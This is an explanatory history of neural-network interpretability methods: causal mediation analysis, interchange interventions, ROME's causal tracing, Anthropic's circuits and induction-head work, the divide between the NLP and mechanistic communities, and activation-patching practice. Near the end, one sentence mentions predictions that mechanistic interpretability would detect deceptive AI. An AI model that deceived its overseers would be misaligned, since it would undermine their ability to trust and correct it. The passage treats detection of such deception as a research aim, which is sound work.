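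The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. Without aspirin the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is 0. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is 0 too. The two effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear systems, and neural networks are not linear.

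Natural effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient to see how much aspirin they would take in each case. A researcher can easily make this kind of comparison in a neural network by running it twice on the same sentence, saving the activations from one run and copying them into the other.

### The nurse and the man

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues treated a change of word as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Then they replaced "nurse" with "man":

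| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Because the ratio varies so much between sentences, they defined the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. (Without rounding the ratios first, it is 93.8.)

To split this effect, they ran the model on one word while giving the mediator the value it had on the other. If the mediator is a single neuron at the position of "nurse" or "man", the four possible runs are:

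| Run | Word in the prompt | Neuron's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | nurse |
| Total effect | man | man |
| Direct effect | man | nurse |
| Indirect effect | nurse | man |

Each effect is the ratio from its run divided by the baseline ratio, minus 1. The run for the indirect effect is now called activation patching.

Suppose the toy network that rates film reviews reads a review with three words of praise, and we raise the number of exclamation marks from one to five. The activations $(h_1, h_2)$ change from (4, 2) to (8, 0) and the score rises from 6 to 8, so the total effect, measured as a difference, is 2. Copying only the new value of $h_1$ into the original run gives (8, 2) and a score of 10, so the indirect effect through $h_1$ is 4. Copying only the new value of $h_2$ gives (4, 0) and a score of 4, so the indirect effect through $h_2$ is −2. The indirect effect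 through one neuron can therefore be larger than the total effect when another neuron has an opposite effect.

The total effect combines bias, here a stereotype about nurses, with ordinary knowledge of English. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have a baseline ratio of 1. If its ratio after "man" were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1, because the model had learned that "man" usually goes with "he".

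### A random network and a check for interactions

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.28 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a network with the same design but random weights. They concluded that training causes the gender bias. Strictly, the comparison shows that training causes the model's response to gendered words, which includes the bias.

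The attention-head experiments used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming". In the stereotypical reading, "she" is the nurse. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was each head's attention weights, which set how much the last word draws on each earlier word.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but swapping the weights of just 10 had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. Vig and colleagues found the 10 by repeatedly adding whichever head raised the effect most, and the first six were in two neighbouring middle layers. The random network showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads lowered the effect, so the 10 match the total partly because the search left those heads out, much as $h_1$ alone exceeds the total in the toy network.

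The random control is also less clear-cut for these sentences. On Winobias, the collection that includes the nurse and the farmer, the average total effect was 0.25 in the trained model and 0.07 in the random one. On a similar collection, Winogender, the averages were 0.10 and 0.05. Vig and colleagues had removed sentences with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of the rest, which makes the average positive for any network. Without this filter, the trained model's average falls to 0.115 on Winobias and 0.02 on Winogender.

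They also tested whether the heads interact. In the GPT-2 models they studied, the effect of swapping all the heads at once differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. They add up when swapping a head's weights changes the output by the same amount whether the sentence contains "she" or "he", and the tests confirmed that this was nearly true. In Pearl's example, by contrast, aspirin affects the patient only if he also takes the drug.

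Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, their individual effects summed to 4.0, but swapping all of them together at the profession word, which is equivalent to changing the word, had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons reinforce each other.

Some of the gap may come from the measure, because changes to a ratio multiply. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by 60%, their separate effects sum to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110. For a single sentence, multiplication alone could turn a sum of 4.0 into 54 at most, which would not explain the whole gap. But these figures are averages over sentences whose effects vary widely, with a total effect of about 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, so they don't show how much the neurons interact.

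The most influential neurons were mainly in the word embeddings and the first layer. This finding is less informative than the one for attention heads, because swapping activations so close to the input is almost the same as changing the word.

The 2020 paper that brought mediation analysis to language models already included a random-network control and a check for interactions. Interactions later caused problems for activation patching. The shorter conference version covered only how few components carried the effect, so its readers would have missed the work on interactions.

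### Correcting a network in mid-sentence

Researchers had changed a language model's activations before. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent network, a type of language model that predates transformers, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural. To correct the network after it had read the subject, they worked out which small change to the activations would move the probe's prediction closer to the right answer, made that change and let the network read on.

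After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the original network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Accuracy on a standard set of 41 difficult sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, which is only three more correct answers (35 instead of 32). On 369 nonsense versions of the same sentences, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or 18 more correct answers.

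The correction relied on knowing the right answer, so it was useful for testing the network but not for improving it. It supported the view that the network used the information the probe had found. But Giulianelli and colleagues did not compare it with an equally large change in a random direction, a control that Elazar and colleagues later included in amnesic probing.

### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

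Vig and colleagues cited this experiment, as did Geiger, Richardson and Potts in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, which appeared in April 2020, the same month as the gender bias paper. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used the same kind of swap to test whether a component plays the role of a particular variable in an algorithm, while Vig and colleagues used it to measure how much of an effect passes through a component.

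The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word. "The children are holding flowers" implies that they are holding plants, but with "not" in both sentences, the second implies the first. A simple algorithm can solve this by finding the relation between the two words, storing it, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

Geiger, Richardson and Potts trained BERT on the task and looked for the stored relation in 36 places, 12 layers at each of three words. Probes did little to narrow the search, because they could recover the relation at 34 of the 36. So the researchers used what they called interchange interventions, in which they ran BERT on one example and replaced the activations at one place with those from another example. If that place stores the relation, BERT's answer should flip when the two examples have different relations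 and stay the same otherwise.

After some trial swaps, the researchers chose the most promising place in BERT and tested every pair of their 2,678 examples there, about 7 million swaps. BERT did not follow the algorithm across the whole dataset, but they found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap had the predicted result. They calculated that if swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

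Pure randomness is easy to reject as a hypothesis, because a network that treats similar words alike will respond regularly to swaps whatever algorithm it uses. The largest group also covers less than 4% of the examples. The word "partially" in the title is therefore appropriate, and the researchers described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) supplied the formal grounding, using a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a complicated one. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, matches each of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether swapping activations there has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

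One example is a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two, store their sum, and then add the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at the suspected location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If that location stores the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stores only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. For single digits there are a million pairs of inputs, and the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network only if every pair gives the predicted output.

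This test shows whether the network uses the information it stores, which probing does not. Integrated gradients would score each place's contribution, but a researcher could not tell from the score what information the place stored or what the network combined it with. The disadvantage of the test is that the researcher has to think of the algorithm first, much as a TCAV user has to think of the concept.

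Geiger and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only Vig's and Elazar's teams had also developed a general method based on changing a model's internal states. In December 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* turned the test into a training method that rewards a network for responding to swaps as a chosen algorithm would.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, later proposed treating "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. They also showed that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction where the algorithm is a chain of three variables. However, Geiger and colleagues define partial effects by starting with the treated patient and undoing one change at a time, while Pearl starts with the untreated patient and introduces one. For the patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin, undoing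 either change removes the cure, so both of their partial effects are 1, while Pearl's are both 0. The two definitions agree when there are no interactions. Otherwise, two papers can correctly report different "indirect effects" for the same component.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) extended mediation analysis from gender bias to factual knowledge, calling their version causal tracing. Most people know the paper as ROME, after its editing method, Rank-One Model Editing.

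Given "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", GPT-2 XL predicts "soccer". Causal tracing involves three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name to obscure who the sentence is about. In the restored run, the noise stays but the researcher puts back one saved activation vector. The indirect effect is how much restoring that vector raises the probability of "soccer" compared with the corrupted run.

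This matches Pearl's formula, with the noisy name as $x^*$ and the clean name as $x$. Adding noise was new, and it meant the researchers didn't need a suitable second sentence for every fact. They did sometimes use one, and copying a single vector from the sentence about Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal changed his predicted sport to soccer. They restored the whole vector for a word at one layer, instead of a single neuron, and repeated this for every word and layer to make a heatmap. They left out the direct effect.

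They averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew:

| Run | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% |
| Corrupted | 8.5% |
| One vector restored, last word of the name, best layer on average | 15.0% |
| One vector restored, last word of the name, best layer for each fact | 19.5% |

Noise reduced the model's performance by 18.5 percentage points, and restoring one vector at a fixed layer recovered 6.5 of them, or about a third. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raises the recovered share to 60%, but picking the maximum each time also favours results that are high by chance.

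Meng and colleagues expected strong effects at the end of the sentence, just before the prediction, but were surprised by the effects at the last word of the name, in the middle layers. These seemed to come mainly from the MLP blocks. To check this, they restored a vector while holding the later MLP blocks in their corrupted state. Vectors from early layers then lost their effect, so it had to pass through the MLPs. Pearl's paper had also defined path-specific effects of this kind.

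The location was less precise than it looks in the heatmaps. Restoring the output of a single MLP block had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time, out of 48. The pattern also had exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the important word was "Windows" rather than "Player".

The noise needed a standard deviation three times that of the model's word embeddings, because at one times the total effect was too small to divide up. Noise this strong can produce embeddings that correspond to no word, but Meng and colleagues also got usable traces with noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings. They found a similar pattern in every model they traced, from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, but they did not trace a randomly initialised model.

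They then tried to rewrite a fact. They treated one of the MLP's weight matrices, $W$, as a lookup table in which a key vector $k_*$ stands for the subject and a value vector $v_*$ for what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they searched for a value that made the model answer "Rome" and stored it under the key for "Eiffel Tower":

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \quad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

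Here $C$ summarises the keys the model typically uses, and the formula gives the vector $\Lambda$ that stores the new value while changing the others as little as possible. After the edit, the language model GPT-J placed the tower across from the Vatican and gave train directions from Berlin to Rome.

Edits worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found strong effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts were stored there, but later editing experiments cast doubt on that conclusion.

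### Who passed the method on

The ROME paper cited Pearl for indirect effects, Vig and colleagues for applying mediation analysis to language models, and a 2021 study by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues for applying it to grammar. It also cited amnesic probing and CausaLM, but none of Geiger's papers. Yonatan Belinkov was an author of both the gender-bias paper and the ROME paper, so the method passed between them through him as well as through citations.

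ROME also connected groups that had little to do with each other. It had funding from a grant for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and from the US defence research agency's XAI programme. The paper acknowledged Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on TCAV, and used a 2021 analysis of transformers by Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues to support its account of attention. Its example of a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also gave people a striking reason to care about mediation analysis, because the example was easier to appreciate than a table of indirect effects.

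Other researchers soon built on ROME. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied its editing method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used causal tracing to choose which layer of a small model to edit, and described the technique as "essentially causal mediation analysis". Other researchers missed the connection to causal mediation analysis and credited activation patching to ROME itself.

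## How a separate mechanistic community formed, 2020–2024

Many of the people who credited activation patching to ROME had come to interpretability through a community that began by studying image recognition models. In March 2020, researchers at OpenAI started the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, mainly about the inner workings of the image classifier InceptionV1.

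### Reading algorithms off the weights

In *Zoom In*, the first paper in the series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) contrasted their approach with most interpretability work, which sought simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying single neurons and the weights between them, even if it took thousands of hours, much as biologists had once turned to cells. They made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, which are directions in activation space; that weights connect these features into small algorithms, or circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

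One example from Olah and colleagues was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. They generated images that made these neurons fire strongly, collected photographs that did the same, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the next started. They also examined the weights and found that the connections from earlier line and curve detectors were arranged in the shape of a curve, and that later neurons for circles and spirals used the curve neurons' output as expected. Finally, they set the weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original neurons.

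These tests provide far more evidence than the top ten sentences that misled people about neurons in BERT. None of them compares the network with an untrained one, but random weights would be very unlikely to form a curve. Olah and colleagues also reported neurons with several unrelated meanings, which were hard to explain this way.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" during this project. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were then the dominant approach for image models and were attracting growing criticism. The critiques of saliency maps were therefore one of the reasons for starting the new field. Researchers could respond to those critiques by giving up saliency maps or by also running every new method on an untrained network. A new name helps them move away from saliency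 maps but doesn't help them adopt that test.

Olah also had personal links to the older work. In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues thanked Ludwig Schubert, a co-author of *Zoom In*, and a "Christopher", presumably Olah, for sharing early work on attributing a network's output to meaningful channels. In its first paper on language models, published in 2021, Olah's team thanked Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on TCAV, and Samuel Bowman, who had tested probes on untrained networks. The founders were in touch with people who knew how interpretability methods fail, though many later arrivals were not.

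### From image models to language models

Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where they began studying language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, describing it as an attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

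They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Attention heads add their results to the residual stream, so one can multiply out the weights and write the scores for the next token as a sum of separate paths. For a model with one layer,

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into activations, and $W_U$ turns activations into a score for each possible next token. For each head $h$, $A^h$ records how much each position attends to every other, and $W_{OV}^h$ determines what the head copies between them. The symbol $\otimes$ combines an operation across positions with one on the activations at each position, and $\mathrm{Id}$ means that nothing moves between positions.

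The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Researchers can read these rules from the weights without running the model on any text, whereas probing and activation patching depend on the examples they choose.

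Elhage and colleagues credited an earlier 2021 paper by Yihe Dong and colleagues with deriving the same sum of paths. They also acknowledged as a serious limitation that they had made little progress on MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Induction heads

With a second layer, one head can use the output of another. Suppose a recipe mentions "olive oil" and later uses the word "olive" again. In the first layer, a head at "oil" records that the previous word was "olive". In the second layer, a head at the later "olive" attends to "oil", because it followed the earlier "olive", and makes "oil" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. It works even for random pairs of tokens, so it does not depend on memorised common phrases.

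A one-layer model cannot do this, because an attention score depends only on the two positions the head compares. Without the earlier head, nothing at "oil" records the word before it. An attention map of the induction head alone would show a link from the later "olive" to "oil" but not how the model produced that link. NLP researchers had argued for years about whether attention maps explain a model's behaviour, and Elhage and colleagues presented this as a case where such a map is informative but incomplete.

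They also pointed out that gradients could miss this mechanism. Suppose the induction head compares two positions and scores the matching one 10 and the other 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, assigns the match 99.995%. The match's share then changes by only about 0.00005 per unit change in its score, compared with 0.25 if the two scores were equal. A gradient-based saliency map would therefore assign almost no importance to the earlier "olive", although the head could not have found "oil" without it.

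Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. A model's loss is its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They tracked 34 transformers through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times.

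In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. In the small models, this happened after about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Other things could have changed in the same period, so Olsson and colleagues altered the models' design to let a head match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. The improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the period when induction heads formed. Removing induction heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning.

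Olsson and colleagues considered this strong causal evidence for small models without MLP blocks. For large models, up to 13 billion parameters, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads accounted for most in-context learning. On their measure, removing most other kinds of head appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because the context then helped with tokens that the model would normally have predicted without it. After the sudden improvement, a two-layer model scored about the same as the largest one, so the measure probably misses much of what people usually mean by in-context learning, such as picking up a new task from a few examples.

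In one of the outside comments Anthropic published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, described replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the first head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

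*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence in larger models. On artificial token sequences, removing all induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. These models therefore need induction heads for that task, but induction heads should matter most on artificial sequences with repeated patterns.

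Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the new community in other respects, but they agree that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies. It explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas NLP researchers had described what individual heads do.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers were using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

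| Meaning | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

The gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues meets both technical definitions but not the narrow cultural one. The narrow cultural definition does cover a newcomer's blog post that only describes what makes a neuron fire, even though such a post falls short of the narrow technical definition. Some researchers in causal interpretability want an even stricter definition that requires a complete pathway from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they do not explain how the model recognises that a passage contains a repeating pattern.

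The most popular guide to the field shows how the cultural meaning became dominant. In it, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, and gave no strict technical definition. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and attributed it to ROME, but did not class ROME itself as mechanistic. ROME cites the earlier work by Vig and colleagues.

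### Why the two communities stayed apart

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split partly to the move from images to language. In 2020, many people regarded image recognition as the core of machine learning and language as an application. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Circuit analysis was a real departure from image research, where saliency maps dominated. But NLP researchers had been probing activations, studying neurons and intervening on models for years, so the contrast that had justified the new name mostly disappeared once Olah's team started working on language models.

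Many of the new researchers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They joined the field because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the risk. From 2021, a training programme called MATS helped many of them enter research. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

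Until mid-2023, these researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. *Transformer Circuits*, for example, announced Anthropic's first language-model paper to LessWrong readers, and Anthropic released a series of YouTube videos with the paper. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers who followed conferences and journals could easily have missed the new community.

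Popular tutorials and reading lists often began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the field from them could become a competent researcher without coming across control tasks for probes or causal mediation analysis. This seems to explain the repeated discoveries better than indifference does, since students are unlikely to look for literature that their introductory guides do not mention.

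Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published NLP interpretability research before the split, so their history comes from one side of it, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the other side's account in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes "substantial cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability in academia and mentions reports, which he presents as unconfirmed, that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on questionable grounds. These reports suggest that the separation was not entirely the newcomers' choice.

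### The case for a new field

Amodei acknowledges that people have wanted to understand the computations inside neural networks for about as long as the networks have existed. He thinks Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything a network does. Elhage and colleagues similarly said their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal. They wanted to explain the whole computation, while the earlier studies mostly described attention patterns.

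There was good reason to try new methods, because existing ones did not provide an algorithm that someone could write out and run. A probe can show that a layer contains information about tense, and mediation analysis can identify heads that affect a pronoun. The hand-built curve detectors and Scherlis's idealised attention patterns test such an algorithm directly. They also make it harder to be satisfied with a plausible label, because an incomplete description measurably reduces performance.

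Elhage and colleagues' reading of transformer weights is a weak reason to date the start of language-model interpretability to 2021. Geiger, Richardson and Potts had already tested whether BERT carried out a particular algorithm in 2020. They had to propose the algorithm first, while Elhage and colleagues derived theirs from the weights, but both groups wanted to know how a model computes its answer. Elhage and colleagues could read the weights so directly only because they had left out the MLP blocks. Researchers who studied larger models returned to interventions on activations, which NLP researchers already used.

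Olsson and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as part of the broader field of interpretability, not as a separate science they had founded. They distinguished it by its focus on a network's internal circuitry.

### What the main papers cited

NLP critics publicly complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work. In a 2023 post, Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote both the gender-bias and ROME papers, said that a prominent paper on controlling language models through their activations had failed to engage with about five years of research. A partial test of this complaint is whether influential mechanistic papers cite four older ones: TCAV, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, and Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks.

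Elhage and colleagues knew the older literature on NLP interpretability and discussed it at some length. They covered earlier studies of attention heads and criticisms of attention as explanation. They described probing as probably the largest line of research on models like BERT and directed readers to a review of it by Anna Rogers and colleagues, but chose not to use probes because they preferred to work from the mechanism.

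Olsson and colleagues referred readers to that discussion instead of repeating it. They cited none of the four markers before the last part of their paper. They did cite Vig's 2019 tool for visualising attention and a 2019 paper in which Elena Voita and colleagues identified specialised heads and pruned the rest. The Voita paper is a closer precedent for removing heads than the gender-bias study.

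Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They cited Vig and colleagues and described their technique, path patching, as a generalisation of mediation analysis. They also cited the formal work by Geiger and colleagues, and the study of misleading neurons in BERT as a warning that explanations can look right and be wrong. They did not cite TCAV, *Sanity Checks* or Hewitt and Liang.

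Most of these omissions are defensible. Neither Olsson's team nor Wang's used saliency maps, concept vectors or trained probes, so they had little need to cite work on them. It matters more whether they used suitable controls. Wang's team did compare the heads they identified as copying names with other heads in the model. When given a name, the identified heads made it one of the five most likely next tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. That comparison shows that the heads are unusual within a trained model, but it doesn't test whether the same analysis would find something convincing in an untrained one.

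These three papers therefore give only limited support to the charge that mechanistic researchers ignored their predecessors. But they came from well-funded teams, and forum posts may have been less careful. The guides and reading lists support the charge more strongly, because they reached more newcomers and gave them a much shorter history.

### Critics within AI safety

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who shared the newcomers' concern about AI risk. In 2022, Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and argued that the interpretability research of the time was largely unproductive. They wanted researchers to develop more benchmarks and to use interpretability more often to debug models and find inputs that make them fail.

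Wang and colleagues cited this argument and tried to answer it. They had found that GPT-2 picks the right name in their sentences partly by detecting which name appears twice, so they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". With both names now appearing twice, GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence instead repeated the name that already appeared twice, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the failure. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit. They also thanked Casper for feedback on the paper, so the critics and the researchers were in contact.

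Casper went further in a 2023 series of Alignment Forum posts, arguing that interpretability researchers in AI safety were isolated from the wider field, had renamed or reinvented existing ideas, and had produced little that engineers could use. As one example, he compared research on neurons with several unrelated meanings to older work on "disentangled" representations, where each internal variable stands for a single thing.

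The comparison is fair, and the founders had already made it. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the problem of mixed neurons was essentially the one that disentanglement researchers studied, although those researchers tended to focus on known features in models that generate images or other data. Amodei likewise traces superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, to a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and to earlier mathematics. The connection to this earlier work became less visible as the new vocabulary spread. Casper's complaint about usefulness was harder to answer by citing earlier work, and mechanistic researchers later took it up themselves.

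### Shared workshops and a wider term

The communities began to mix in 2023. Researchers presented work they called mechanistic at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and the BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. In 2024, ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability whose organisers included Nanda, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva. Geva had studied the MLP blocks of language models in 2020. A 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, included Nanda, Casper, Geiger and Wattenberg among its many authors.

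Saphra and Wiegreffe told the 2024 BlackboxNLP audience that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended BlackboxNLP or ACL conferences, despite invitations. Mechanistic researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops. ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review had discouraged them, but ACL has since dropped the restrictions. Meanwhile, NLP researchers increasingly adopted the "mechanistic" label, which attracted students and funding.

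Research topics also spread quickly from one group to the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and many researchers followed. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. Mechanistic researchers even returned to gradient-based attribution methods, which Olah had wanted to leave behind, and began applying them to a model's internal parts.

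By 2026, the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability was accepting posters on linear probes, and many people used the term for any method that examines weights or activations. Barez and colleagues' causal definition is narrower than this common usage. Some now call the original aim of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. The change in meaning affects how to read older work. Someone who predicted in a 2022 forum post that mechanistic interpretability would detect deceptive AI probably meant reverse-engineering the model's algorithms, so a successful lie-detecting probe would not show that the prediction was right.

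## Activation patching and the limits of causal localisation, 2022–2026

Whatever they called their work, researchers who wanted to find the part of a language model behind some behaviour usually used activation patching. After ROME, they used it to study arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and computer code. Patching supports stronger causal claims than a saliency map or a probe, because the experimenter changes the network and measures the effect. But it involves more choices than it first appears to, and from 2023 researchers found that these choices can determine the result.

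### Restoring and disrupting

A patching experiment runs a model on two prompts. The model completes the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The corrupted prompt changes a chosen detail, such as the landmark in "The Louvre is in". The experimenter can copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether "Rome" comes back, or from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether "Rome" disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first method denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary.

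The two can give opposite results. Suppose that components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both components are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is.

| | Restore A in the corrupted run | Disrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | output stays at 0 | output falls from 1 to 0 |
| A OR B | output rises from 0 to 1 | output stays at 1 |

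In an AND gate, input A looks irrelevant when restored alone but essential when disrupted. In an OR gate, the reverse is true. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates in transformers where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where one head can stand in for another. This lesson was already available in 2001, since Pearl's example of a patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin is also an AND gate.

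The corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can detect. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts of the model that process language, and patching from the Louvre sentence finds those that process the landmark. Neither would reveal a component that only detects that the sentence is about a place, because every prompt is about a place. Some researchers avoid the second prompt by setting activations to zero or to their average, but this can put the network in a state that no input would produce. Copying activations from another real input, which many researchers call resample ablation, reduces that risk.

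Activation patching also requires a measure of how much a patch changes the model's output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the 2020 study of gender bias used the same measure on another scale. On the logarithmic scale, effects that multiply the ratio add up. Using probability alone can hide components that hurt performance, because the probability of the right answer may already be near zero in the corrupted run and have little room to fall.

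Ordinary patching affects everything later in the network. In path patching, the experimenter lets the change reach only one chosen component, which shows whether one component acts on the output directly or through another. The method explicitly draws on mediation analysis.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published on the Alignment Forum in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. As Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP*, a hypothesis about a mechanism implies that many changes should leave the computation unaffected. If a head matters only because it registers which name occurs twice, then replacing its activation with one from any other sentence that repeats the same name should not affect performance. The experimenter makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and measures how much performance remains. Geiger's group had been using interchange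 interventions, which rest on the same reasoning, since 2020.

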